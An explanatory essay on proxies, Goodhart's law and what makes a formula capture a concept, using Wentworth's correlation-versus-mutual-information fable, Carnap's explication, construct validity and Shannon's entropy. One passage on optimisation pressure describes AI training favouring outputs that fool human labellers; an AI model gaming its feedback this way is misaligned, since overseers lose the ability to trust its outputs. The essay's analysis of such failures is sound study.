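# Proxies and adequate formalisations: when a formula captures a concept, and why optimising a proxy breaks it

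## What is the difference between a proxy and a formula that captures a concept?

A proxy is a quantity that people measure in place of something else they care about, called the target. Schools use examination marks as a proxy for learning, governments use gross domestic product as a proxy for prosperity, and central banks have used the quantity of money in circulation as a guide to future inflation. The target is often vague, or slow or expensive to observe. A measure is any formula or procedure that assigns a number to each case. People can get that number straight away, and if it usually goes up and down with the target, most are content to use it.

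A formula is an adequate formalisation of a concept when the properties people expect of the concept follow from the formula, including properties nobody had in mind when choosing it. Such a formula can be hard to distinguish from a proxy, since both give sensible numbers in familiar cases. The difference tends to appear when somebody tries to push the number up or down, so the philosophical question of what makes a good definition has become tied to practical questions about targets, quotas and incentives.

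### A fable about secret messages

AI alignment researcher John Wentworth illustrates the difference with a story in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?* (2021). In the early twentieth century, people want to measure how much information one variable contains about another, such as how much a noisy thermometer reading reveals about an engine's real temperature. The statistician Karl Pearson suggests using the square of his correlation coefficient. Bell Telephone engineers later take on a military contract to ensure that a signal outsiders can observe contains no information about a secret message, so they design the system to have zero correlation between the two. A few years later, a colonel complains that the enemy has been reading the messages.

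Claude Shannon, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposes measuring mutual information instead. The engineers redesign the system so that the secret and the leaked signal have zero mutual information, and the leak stops.

Pearson, Shannon and their formulas are real, but the story about the contract and the colonel is invented. One reader of the essay objected that it is risky to draw lessons from made-up history. That is a fair worry about fables in general, but this one does little harm because the argument relies only on a mathematical fact from it, which readers can check with four numbers.

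### Correlation and mutual information

The correlation between two variables X and Y is

ρ(X, Y) = (E[XY] − E[X] · E[Y]) / (σ_X · σ_Y)

where E stands for the average over all cases and σ for the standard deviation, a measure of how far a variable typically strays from its average. The top line is positive when X and Y tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing by the standard deviations keeps the result between −1 and 1. It reaches either end only when all the cases lie exactly on a sloping straight line.

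Wentworth lists three properties that make ρ² look like a measure of information. It is zero when the variables carry no information about each other, it is one only when each variable completely determines the other, and it is symmetric, so X gives as much information about Y as Y does about X. It is also easy to calculate. All of this is true, but none of it guarantees that zero correlation means no information, which is what the engineers needed. The first property guarantees only the converse, that no information means zero correlation.

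Mutual information starts from Shannon's entropy,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of each value of X. Entropy is the average number of bits, or binary digits, that a sender needs to communicate the value of X using the best possible code over many messages. (Shannon also proved that a short list of requirements leaves only this formula, up to a choice of unit.) If the receiver already knows Y, the sender may need fewer bits. Writing H(X|Y) for that smaller average, the mutual information is the saving:

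I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The second form shows when the saving vanishes. It is zero exactly when p(x, y) = p(x) p(y) for every pair of values, that is, when X and Y are independent. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* works through a table of this kind, in which the entropy of the pair comes out equal to the two separate entropies added together. An enemy who observes y in such a case is left with the same odds on every possible secret as before, and no calculation on y, however clever, will improve them. This is what the engineers wanted from the words "no information". (A positive value is harder to interpret, since it can include links that no real computer could exploit.)

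### A leak with zero correlation

Suppose the leaked signal Y takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and the secret X is Y².

| Leaked signal Y | Secret X = Y² | Product XY |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | −8 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 |

The average of Y is 0, the average of X is 2.5 and the average of the products is 0. The numerator of the correlation formula is therefore 0 − 2.5 × 0 = 0, so the correlation is zero. The best straight line for predicting the secret from the signal is flat, and it predicts 2.5 whatever the signal is.

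An enemy can recover the secret every time by squaring the signal. The secret is 1 or 4 with equal chance, so H(X) is 1 bit. Knowing the signal removes all uncertainty about the secret, so H(X|Y) is 0. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the whole secret, and a rule requiring zero mutual information would have excluded this design.

The engineers could patch their old rule. If they also required zero correlation between the secret and the square of the signal, they would catch this leak, because that correlation is 1. Another leak would then need another function, and in Wentworth's telling the design constraints accumulate. If one function equals 1 when X has a particular value x and 0 otherwise, and another does the same for a value y of Y, then zero correlation between them means that p(x, y) = p(x) p(y). Requiring this for every pair of values gives independence, which is the same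 condition as zero mutual information. The engineers could therefore have reached Shannon's rule one patch at a time, but partway through they could not have known how many leaks were left.

Wentworth retells the story in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), using electronic equipment that leaks a radio signal. The designers again settle for zero correlation, but the adversary recovers the internal signals from fourth-order statistics, which average products of four values rather than the two used in correlation. This time he draws a stronger conclusion, that some formulas still capture their concept however hard they are optimised. He calls such a formula the "True Name" of its concept.

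### Goodhart's law

In both versions Wentworth explains the failure of correlation by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it. The law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation, which they could not set directly, so they began to steer by the growth of the money supply. There are several ways to count money, depending on which bank deposits one includes. According to Charles Goodhart's own account, *Goodhart's law* (reposted in 2018), each country chose the count that had so far shown the most stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years would have done some damage anyway, but he found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed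 most extreme in the counts that central banks had chosen.

Britain was one of the cases. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) calls the experience of running the system that the British authorities adopted in 1971 "troublesome and at times unhappy". He had offered his law at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

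Goodhart calls his law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's more careful argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy may not hold under the new one. Radix UK's *Big data* reports his remark that he is better known for this line than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

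The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view by studying social programmes, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that he arguably got there first. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference. Campbell argues that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the indicator will corrupt the activity it is meant to monitor.

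Campbell supports the first claim by comparing votes with census returns in Chicago. People there trusted the census more, even though it had very few safeguards and the vote had elaborate ones. Campbell thinks they were right, because votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently hardly anyone had used the census for political decisions. For the second claim, he turns to police departments under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. Some officers didn't record complaints until they had solved them, which made the statistic unreliable. But a burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, and this undermined justice as well as the statistic. Campbell admits his evidence is mostly anecdotal.

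The wording that most people now quote, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later still, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997). She was writing about the spread of audit in British universities, in *'Improving ratings'*. FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* quotes the sentence with its page number. By "target" she means a figure that people have to reach, not the thing they ultimately care about. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects to get one.

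These versions differ in strength and scope. Goodhart described a tendency in statistical regularities. Strathern's version has no "tend to" and, read literally, covers every measure, including mutual information. Wentworth's version covers only proxies, which leaves open the possibility that a formula that is more than a proxy would survive optimisation. Much of the disagreement about how widely Goodhart's law applies is about whether any formula does so outside mathematics.

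### The Soviet nail factory

The standard illustration of Goodhart's law, which Wentworth also uses, is a Soviet nail factory. Planners reward the factory for the number of nails it makes, so it makes huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. They then switch to rewarding total weight, and the factory makes a few nails that are too heavy to use.

It is uncertain whether any of this happened. Newsweek printed a version in 1957 that was set in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, and added that the manager never made medium-sized nails because neither quota gave him a reason to. But the Soviet satirical magazine Krokodil had already run a cartoon, apparently in 1954, about a factory that met its whole plan with one gigantic nail. Newsweek may have reported a joke as fact, or the cartoonist may have been exaggerating a practice that readers recognised. Campbell gives the nails as an example of what planning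 by weight or by number led to, and cites two scholarly studies of Soviet industry from the 1950s.

The story of the factory with two quotas may well be folklore, but Soviet managers did distort what they made to suit the unit of the plan. A plant in Tambov avoided switching production to better chemical equipment because the new models were lighter and the plan measured output by weight. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1977 that Soviet sheet steel was notoriously heavy and thick for a similar reason.

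### Optimisation pressure

The colonel's enemy and the nail factory both involve optimisation pressure, which is how strongly cases are selected or produced for scoring high on a measure. An editor who assumes that longer essays are more thorough applies very little pressure by printing the longer of two essays, but a great deal by printing the longest of ten thousand, which will probably be unreadable.

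The factory manager applies pressure deliberately. He need not wish the planners any harm, and he may even regret the tiny nails, but they pay him to meet the quota. The enemy in the fable is an adversary who gains from exactly those cases where the measure and the target differ, and so looks for them. The engineers also apply some pressure, because they adjust their design until the correlation reaches zero and then stop, even if other dependence remains.

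Selection can also put pressure on a measure, even when nobody is trying to beat it. Wentworth imagines people labelling an AI system's outputs as good or bad, and a training process that favours the outputs labelled "good". When the labellers mistake a bad output for a good one, training favours that too. He compares this to food made for Instagram. Food that looks good usually is good, but when cooks compete over photographs, they end up making things like an elaborate milkshake that is awkward to drink and tastes mediocre.

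### Accurate so far

It would be easy to conclude that the engineers had simply not tested correlation enough. But suppose that every pair of signals they had ever met was jointly normal, the pattern that arises when a signal with a bell-shaped distribution picks up independent noise of the same shape. For such pairs there is an exact relation between the two measures:

I(X; Y) = −½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

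Zero correlation then means zero information, and a higher ρ² always means more information. The engineers could have tested a million such pairs, and both formulas would have ranked them in the same order by how much information they shared. The engineers would have been right to trust correlation for those signals, but that would not have helped them with a signal whose square was the secret.

A proxy can be accurate in every case anyone has seen and still not be the concept. Real proxies often have a good record of this kind. The central banks chose their monetary targets because the past figures were so steady, and Campbell observes that weight, number and monetary value were all useful summaries of a Soviet factory's output until they became its official goal. Wentworth suggests seeing Goodhart's law as a failure to generalise, because the proxy's record comes entirely from earlier situations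 and optimisation creates situations unlike them.

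## What must a formula do to capture a concept, and how can that be tested?

A formula can agree with its target in every familiar case and still fail to capture the concept, as correlation did, so agreement in those cases is not enough to show that a formula is adequate. Much of the philosophical debate about what else is needed goes back to Rudolf Carnap, a logician and philosopher of science. He used the term "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves the same purposes.

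### Carnap's four criteria

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap sets four requirements for a new concept meant to replace an old one. It should be similar enough that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. It should be exact, with explicit rules that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state many general truths, such as laws of nature or theorems. It should also be simple, though he cares least about this.

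One of Carnap's own examples is the step from "warmer", as judged by touch, to temperature. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, checks it against the four criteria. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers supply exact rules, and temperature appears in simple laws such as the one relating the pressure and volume of a gas. The match is imperfect, because after a night outdoors a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, but people don't reject thermometers for that reason.

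Carnap allows much larger mismatches if the new concept is more fruitful. "Fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap calls "piscis", because they could state more laws about it. He admits that the two concepts "do not even approximately coincide".

Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015) point out in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization* that exactness is a matter of degree and that people can explicate the same concept several times. Their example is the history of deductive argument. Aristotle started from the debates held in Plato's Academy and defined a deduction as an argument whose conclusion follows of necessity from what the speakers have laid down. This left out arguments from analogy and example, which debaters used all the time. His formal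 system then covered only arguments with two premises, built from four kinds of sentence such as "All A is B". Each step made the concept more precise and narrowed what it covered. Whether the added precision justifies the narrower coverage depends on what people want the concept for, and De Benedetto (2023) notes that Carnap himself came to judge exactness relative to a particular task.

### Strawson's objection

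The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not help someone puzzled by an ordinary concept. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to a person who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that answering a question about an everyday concept with rules for a scientific one is "to change the subject".

Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome, a machine made for cutting them, and he isn't evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife by doing so.

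Carnap defends replacing ordinary concepts with exact ones by pointing out that nobody would accuse a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. *Explication Defended* (Maher 2007) objects that the bacteriologist never had a problem about pocketknives, whereas the philosopher's problem was about the ordinary concept. It adds that nobody can tell whether a new concept serves the old purposes without understanding the old concept well. Maher offers a better defence. Suppose a philosopher wants to know whether an ordinary sentence is true, and proves that an exact counterpart of it is false. This doesn't settle the original question, but it can help in three ways. Constructing the counterpart often shows that the original sentence was ambiguous. If the exact concepts have matched the ordinary ones elsewhere, they probably match here too. And the philosopher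 can translate the proof back into ordinary words and see whether it is still convincing.

Pinder thinks the slogan about changing the subject captures only part of Strawson's objection, because Strawson also wanted an explanation of how the puzzle arose. If a room feels warm to one man and cold to another, they may start to wonder whether it is really warm or cold at all. With a thermometer they can agree on a number, but they still won't know why the question seemed so hard.

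The same complaint has returned in recent debates about whether philosophers should redesign concepts. In *Changing the Subject*, Sundell (2020) describes it as asking about the Fs and getting an answer about the Gs. Users of a proxy are in this position without knowing it, unlike Carnap's zoologists, who knew that they had moved from one concept to another and why. For example, users of a proxy ask about information and get an answer about linear relationships.

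### The paradox of adequate formalisation

Dutilh Novaes and Reck see a deeper difficulty, the "paradox of adequate formalization". A formula has to match a concept closely enough to count as a formula for it. But people want the formula because they hope to learn something new from it, and the closer the match, the less there seems to be to learn. The philosopher C. H. Langford had raised a similar puzzle about philosophical analysis in 1942. An analysis that is identical to the concept it analyses is uninformative, and one that is not identical is incorrect. Carnap knew of the puzzle and responded by requiring similarity rather than identity.

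A referee suggested to Dutilh Novaes and Reck that the tension between similarity and fruitfulness is only a trade-off between criteria. They disagree because some similarity has to remain, however much weight one gives to fruitfulness. But the referee seems to have a point. People don't see all the consequences of what they already accept, so a formula can match a concept exactly and still surprise them. For example, the definition of a prime number matches the concept exactly, but it took a proof to show that there are infinitely many primes.

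A formula can also be useful when it has hardly any similarity to the concept. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical rules. In a typical study, trained counsellors predicted students' first-year grades after a 45-minute interview. They also had each student's school grades, several aptitude tests and a personal statement. A formula that used only the school grades and one aptitude test did better than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Dutilh Novaes and Reck count this as a success for exactness, but they don't claim that such rules are explications. The rules are proxies, which statisticians fit to past data, assuming that the old patterns will continue.

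### Construct validity

Meehl also worked on a harder case, where there is nothing to check the number against. A counsellor's prediction can be compared with the student's grades, but a psychologist with a new anxiety questionnaire has no independent measure of how anxious people really are. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Meehl proposed testing the questionnaire through the theory surrounding it. If, according to the theory, anxiety rises before surgery, falls after a sedative and makes difficult tasks harder, then scores should rise and fall at the same points and be higher among people who struggle with difficult tasks. Cronbach and Meehl call this system of laws a nomological network, and the questionnaire gains construct validity as its scores fit more of the network. If a prediction fails, the questionnaire may not measure anxiety, the theory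 may be wrong, or the experiment may have been a poor test of it.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden gave a rival account in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). For them, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A mercury thermometer qualifies because a rise in temperature makes the mercury expand. A correlation is at most evidence of such a causal link. Children's shoe size, for instance, goes up with their reading ability because both increase with age. But better reading doesn't cause bigger feet, so shoe size is not a measure of reading. Cronbach and Meehl could reach the same conclusion, but only if someone included a prediction about how extra reading lessons would affect shoe size.

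The causal account gives a clearer answer about shoes, but it is awkward to apply to concepts such as prosperity or social class. Income is part of what many people mean by class, so a high income is not an effect of class in the way that a high thermometer reading is an effect of heat. The account also concerns instruments more than definitions. It helps someone decide whether a thermometer responds to temperature, but not whether temperature was the right concept to replace "warmer".

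Many researchers report neither kind of evidence. The psychologist Jessica Flake and her colleagues examined 97 scales for things like gratitude and self-esteem, all from studies in a large replication project. Gupta, in *Why fuzzy definitions are a problem in the social sciences*, reports that 54 of the scales had no citation, which suggests that the researchers had made them up for those studies.

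These standards describe a good formula but don't show how to spot a bad one early. People can apply at least five tests before a formula has a long record, and often before collecting any data.

### Test 1: derive a property nobody used to choose the formula

The most direct test is to take a property that people expect of the concept but that wasn't used to choose the formula, and try to prove it from the formula. The engineers in Wentworth's fable expected "no information" to mean that an enemy could learn nothing. They could have worked out on paper that this follows from zero mutual information but not from zero correlation.

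The property can be as modest as having some examples. The computer scientist Richard Lipton calls a prime p "special" if p + 2 and p + 4 are also prime, in *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010). One of any three such numbers is divisible by 3, so the only special prime is 3 itself. He also tells a story about a student at Princeton who wrote a thesis on functions that satisfy

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y|^α

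for some constant K. Mathematicians use this condition with α up to 1 to pick out functions that don't change too abruptly. The student studied the case where α is greater than 1 and proved many theorems about it. At his defence, a visiting professor asked for an example that wasn't constant, and there are none. If one cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into n equal steps, the function can change by at most K/n^α on each step, and so by at most K · n/n^α overall. When α is 2 this is K/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the function can't change at all. Lipton hopes the story is an urban legend. (One of his readers remembered hearing it as a Princeton undergraduate in 1977, in a kinder version where the student passed with a good grade.)

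When a formula lacks a property we expected, either the formula or the expectation is wrong, and it can be hard to know which. Translating the proof back into ordinary words, as Maher advises, helps decide. The philosopher Jean Nicod claimed that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when somebody finds an F that is G. Carl Hempel defended the claim for cases with no background evidence, while I. J. Good rejected it. Maher defined "makes more probable" exactly and proved that the claim is false under that definition. He then restated the proof without the formalism and found that it still made sense, so he concluded that the expectation was wrong and kept the formula.

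The expectation could fail if, for example, someone thinks all unicorns are probably white mainly because there are probably no unicorns. Finding a white unicorn would remove that reason and leave open what colour the next one will be.

A formula can capture a concept without meeting every expectation people have of it. In set theory, the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ is usually defined as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. This makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of anyone's ordinary idea of a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) argues that this is no objection, because the definition meets the one requirement mathematicians have, that two pairs are equal exactly when their first items match and their second items match. This defence works only when people agree on the requirements, as they do for ordered pairs but may not for a concept like fairness.

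### Test 2: hide the names and read the concept back

In the essay *Math That Clicks*, AI researcher Alex Turner suggests testing a formula by working back from it to the concept, a step people usually skip. The test is to remove the formula's suggestive names and symbols, show it to someone who knows the concept, and see whether the concept comes to mind. Turner credits the idea to Andrew Critch.

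Turner imagines a castaway whose rescuers won't take him to safety until he has formalised "gaining information". He thinks about watching a series of coin flips to work out how biased the coin is. As he learns more, he becomes more confident in the true answer, so he defines the information gained about a hypothesis h from evidence e as the rise in its probability:

gain = P(h | e) − P(h)

The castaway checks his formula against memorising history facts and hearing a friend's address, and it fits both. But a reader who saw only the right-hand side would think of growing confidence, and people can learn things that make them less confident. For example, astronomers who trusted Newton's mechanics found that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way the theory couldn't explain. If this lowered their confidence in the theory from 99% to 60%, the formula would give a gain of −0.39, as if they had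 lost information by observing Mercury.

Turner's preferred replacement starts from surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what happened. Surprisal is never negative. If the astronomers had given Mercury's behaviour a 1% chance, they received about 6.6 bits. Defining information as a fall in entropy would not have been enough, because their entropy about Newton rose from 0.08 bits to 0.97, which would make the information negative. Mutual information avoids this only because it averages over everything they might have seen.

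The test depends on a reader's judgement, and a generous reader may supply what the formula lacks or overlook what it contains. One of Turner's own examples of a name that matches its mathematics is the contraction, a function that brings points closer together. A commenter objected that this isn't quite the definition, because a contraction must reduce every distance to at most some fixed fraction, less than 1, of its original length. The main theorem about contractions, which guarantees a point that the function leaves where it is, depends on this condition. The function √(x² + 1) brings any two numbers closer together, but its value is always larger than x, so it has no such point. Someone who took the formula to mean only "brings points closer" would miss the condition that the theorem needs.

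### Test 3: find a task whose answer is the formula's value

A formula has an operational meaning if its value is the answer to a practical question that somebody could ask without knowing the formula. Mutual information has such a meaning for noisy communication lines. Suppose a line randomly flips 11% of the binary digits sent through it. If the sender uses 0 and 1 equally often, the mutual information between input and output is half a bit per digit. Shannon proved that this is also the highest rate at which anyone can send messages down the line with as few errors as they like, so sending a thousand-digit message takes about two thousand digits.

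Correlation also has an operational meaning. Its square is the share of the squared error that disappears when one predicts X from Y with the best straight line. Zero correlation therefore protects a secret only against adversaries limited to linear prediction. If the engineers had stated the guarantee this way, they would probably have rejected it.

Stating the task also shows where a good formula stops being useful. The result about noisy lines holds for long messages, and is much less informative about a line that the sender can use only once. It also doesn't account for how close a guess is. Suppose someone has to guess a number between 1 and 10, with all ten equally likely. Learning whether it is odd or even gives exactly one bit of information, and so does learning whether it is above or below 5½. But the average squared error of the best guess falls from 8.25 to 8 in the first case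 and to 2 in the second, so the first bit is of little use to someone who needs a close guess.

### Test 4: change the units, the apparatus or the labels

If a formula captures something about the world, its result shouldn't depend on arbitrary choices about how to measure that thing. Suppose an engineer choosing a lubricant for a bearing measures "slipperiness" by pouring each liquid onto a tilted table and timing how long it takes to run off. The times depend on the tilt, the length of the table, how fast he pours and what the table is made of. This matters because no simple rule converts one set-up's times into another's. Water beads and rolls off a waxed table but clings to clean glass, so changing the table could change which of two liquids counts as more slippery.

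To measure viscosity, one instead puts the liquid between two plates, slides one plate over the other, and divides the force per unit area by the rate at which the liquid shears. For water or a simple oil, this ratio is the same at any speed and with any gap or plates, so an engineer can use the laboratory value for a bearing. The ratio also applies to gases, which cannot be tested by pouring. The same test also shows where the ratio is limited, because ketchup gets thinner the faster one stirs it, so no single number describes its viscosity.

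When we measure information, the accidental choice is how to label the signals. In the leak that defeated the engineers, the signals were −2, −1, 1 and 2, and the secret was the square of the signal. Suppose they rename the signal −2 as 5 and change nothing else. The enemy still sees four different signals and learns exactly as much from each, so the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the correlation rises from 0 to about 0.81.

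The entropy of a continuous quantity, such as a length, depends on the unit of measurement. The usual formula gives a value about 10 bits higher in millimetres than in metres. This problem doesn't affect mutual information, which is a difference between two entropies, so the extra bits cancel.

### Test 5: look for the worst thing that satisfies the definition

Defining a sorting program as one whose output is in order admits a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. The obvious repair is to also require that the output contain exactly the records in the input. Lipton once got this fuller definition from someone he asked, and he shows that it still admits a program that many buyers wouldn't want.

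Suppose a user sorts a list of Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Alice Jones by surname, which puts the two Joneses first, and then by first name. The program has to put both Alices ahead of Bob, but the definition allows it to put Alice Smith before Alice Jones, undoing the surname order. To prevent this, the definition must also require the program to leave tied records in their existing order, which programmers call a stable sort. Some of Lipton's readers replied that anyone who wants a stable sort should ask for one, since many uses don't need it. That seems right, so when a test finds a bad case, people still have to decide whether it matters for their purposes.

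A more famous example is the definition of a curve as the path of a point that moves continuously across a square for one minute. This seems natural, but Giuseppe Peano discovered such a path that passes through every point of the square. Lipton takes this to show that the definition was wrong, and suggests requiring the motion to be smooth.

Smoothness works because it limits the point's speed. If the point never moves faster than K per minute, then in 1/n of a minute it stays inside a square with sides of 2K/n. The whole path therefore fits inside n such squares, whose total area, 4K²/n, shrinks to zero as n grows. But requiring smoothness also excludes the outline of the Koch snowflake, a crinkled line of infinite length that most people would call a curve. So it is worth checking a definition for good cases it excludes as well as bad ones it admits.

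The computer scientist Ryan Williams pointed out in a comment to Lipton that one could also keep the definition and conclude that curves are stranger than anyone had thought. He finds it hard to say which response is right unless the surprise is a contradiction or makes the definition trivial. He suspects that people tend to revise their intuitions when both responses look equally reasonable. Mathematicians largely revised their intuitions about curves, and the standard definition of a curve in topology still includes Peano's curve.

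### Cognition, Convergence, Corroboration

All five tests apply to an existing formula. In *3C's*, John Wentworth and David Lorell describe a procedure for arriving at one, which ends with a version of the first test. It is meant for concepts that people can already communicate about but have not yet put into mathematics. Their example is teleology, the study of purpose, where the question is what it means in physical terms to say that the heart's purpose is to pump blood.

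They begin with cognition, asking what goes on in one person's mind when that person sees the heart as having a purpose. They answer that the person thinks of the heart as having been optimised to do something, and they regard this view as close to the standard one among philosophers. They treat the answer only as a starting point because it relies on introspection, which they admit is unreliable.

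The next step is to look at where people's judgements converge. Different people mostly agree on which things look optimised and what for, even when they are wrong about the cause. Thousands of years ago, people recognised that living things were somehow fitted for their lives, although they credited a designer and knew nothing of evolution. They could tell by watching a heron in its usual surroundings, without knowing its ancestry, so they must all have been picking up some pattern in the heron. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the heron has many parts in improbable states, all "in a consistent direction". Ideally, they would express this mathematically and prove that different observers would settle on the same pattern.

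Proving that would still not be enough, because people also agree on which things are dogs. The last step, corroboration, is to derive further properties of the pattern and compare them with what people expect of purpose. In particular, one should be able to prove that the pattern appears in roughly the systems that something has optimised, and in no others. If the comparison fails, one revises the pattern, the account of what is going on in the mind, or the intuition itself. Wentworth and Lorell give no method for choosing which to revise.

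The teleology example falls well short of this. Wentworth and Lorell call their pattern underspecified and say they are not very confident in it, and they prove neither the convergence nor the link with optimisation. The pattern also has trouble with the worst-case test. In a footnote, they suggest defining "improbable" as "having an unusually short description". A grain of salt has a very short description for its size, because its atoms repeat one simple arrangement in the same orientation throughout, but few people would say it has a purpose. A defender could reply that cooling or drying is a kind of optimisation, but this would extend the concept far beyond examples like hearts and herons.

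One commenter asked how the method would distinguish between large beaks with different histories. A large beak might result from selection for a certain food, but also from a run of accidental deaths among small-beaked birds, a single unhelpful mutation, or sexual selection. The reply was to look at other features. If selection for food shaped the beak, both its shape and size should suit that food, and so should the rest of the bird, whereas an accident would not produce several features suited to the same food. This is a sensible way to gather evidence, but it works better for whole birds than for single traits. Without other evidence, a large beak remains ambiguous even if it has a purpose.

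Another commenter objected to starting from the existing concept, since it may be badly confused. This commenter prefers a kind of "unseeing", which means setting familiar concepts aside, looking again at the things that prompted them, and searching for any pattern from which a lot follows. If the result doesn't match the original intuition, it may still be a better concept. Carnap would probably have sympathised, since the zoologists in his example did much the same with fish. But anyone who follows this advice can no longer treat a mismatch with the old concept as a sign of error, and has to judge the new one by how fruitful it is.

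## How many formulas do the requirements leave?

Before testing a formula, one can ask whether the reasons for choosing it would have supported a different formula just as well. Wentworth borrows an analogy from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, in which the requirements are like a set of equations and the formulas that meet them are like its solutions. There can be many such formulas, exactly one or none.

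### Many formulas

Wentworth gave three reasons for using ρ²: it is zero when the variables carry no information about each other, it is one only when each variable determines the other, and it is symmetric. He offers two other formulas that he thinks also have the first two properties.

One of them replaces X and Y by their exponentials, giving ρ(e^X, e^Y)². If X and Y are independent, so are e^X and e^Y, and the result is zero. If the result is one, e^Y is a straight-line function of e^X. No two numbers have the same exponential, so each variable determines the other. Swapping X and Y doesn't change the result, so this formula has all three properties. Any other function that never gives two numbers the same value would also work, so infinitely many formulas have these properties.

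Wentworth's other example, ρ(X², sin Y + 2Y − 3)², does less well. It is 0 when the variables are independent, but squaring X loses its sign. When the formula equals 1, X determines Y, because sin Y + 2Y − 3 always rises with Y, but Y may determine only the size of X. The formula also isn't symmetric. It gives 1 if X is the leaked signal from the earlier example (−2, −1, 1 or 2) and Y is the secret (the signal's square), but 0 if the two are swapped.

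The exponential version is enough to make Wentworth's point. It gives that leak a score of about 0.14, so engineers using it would have rejected the design. But suppose the signal takes the values ln 3, ln 4, ln 6 and ln 7, and the secret is 4 for the two outer values and 1 for the two inner ones. The exponentials of the signals are 3, 4, 6 and 7, which lie symmetrically around 5, so the exponential version gives zero even though the enemy can read the secret exactly. Plain ρ² is about 0.01 here, so engineers using the old rule would have caught this leak. The three reasons don't favour either formula, so they give the engineers no grounds for expecting either one to protect a secret.

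### One formula

Adding a requirement can reduce the list to a single formula. For example, the average of |X − mean|^p measures how spread out a quantity X is, for any positive power p. Suppose we also require the spread of a sum of independent quantities to equal the sum of their spreads. A fair coin toss that gives +1 or −1 has a spread of 1 whatever p is, so the total of two independent tosses should have a spread of 2. That total is 0 half the time and +2 or −2 otherwise, so its spread is ½ · 2^p, which equals 2 only when p is 2. With p = 2 the formula is the variance, which meets the requirement for all independent quantities.

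Shannon did something similar for uncertainty in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He wanted a measure H that depends only on the probabilities of the possible outcomes, and he set three requirements:

1. H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump.
2. When all outcomes are equally likely, H is larger if there are more of them.
3. If someone splits a choice into two successive choices, the original H is the sum of the H of each choice, weighted by how often that choice arises.

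The third requirement is known as grouping. Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can pick among them directly, or first toss a fair coin between the first outcome and the other two, and then, if necessary, choose between those two with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. The second choice arises only half the time, so

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ · H(2/3, 1/3)

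Shannon proved that the only formula meeting all three requirements is −K Σ p log p, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit. The proof starts with equally likely outcomes, where A(n) is the uncertainty of a choice among n of them. Choosing one of eight is the same as making three successive choices between two, so the grouping requirement gives A(8) = 3 · A(2). In general, A(s^m) = m · A(s).

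Next, we compare different numbers of outcomes through their powers. Since 3¹⁰ is 59,049, it lies between 2¹⁵ (32,768) and 2¹⁶ (65,536). By the second requirement, 10 · A(3) therefore lies between 15 · A(2) and 16 · A(2), so A(3) is between 1.5 and 1.6 times A(2). Using 3¹⁰⁰ instead narrows this to between 1.58 and 1.59. The only ratio consistent with every such comparison is log₂ 3, about 1.585. The same argument works for any n, so A(n) = K log n.

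Unequal probabilities come from dividing equally likely outcomes into groups. Imagine six tickets, of which three are red, two are blue and one is green. Drawing a ticket has an uncertainty of log₂ 6, taking K as 1. But one could also draw the colour first, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and then a ticket of that colour. By grouping,

log₂ 6 = H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 + ⅙ log₂ 1

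This gives an H of about 1.46 bits, the same as Shannon's formula. Tickets can produce any probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers, and continuity extends the formula to the rest, such as 1/√2.

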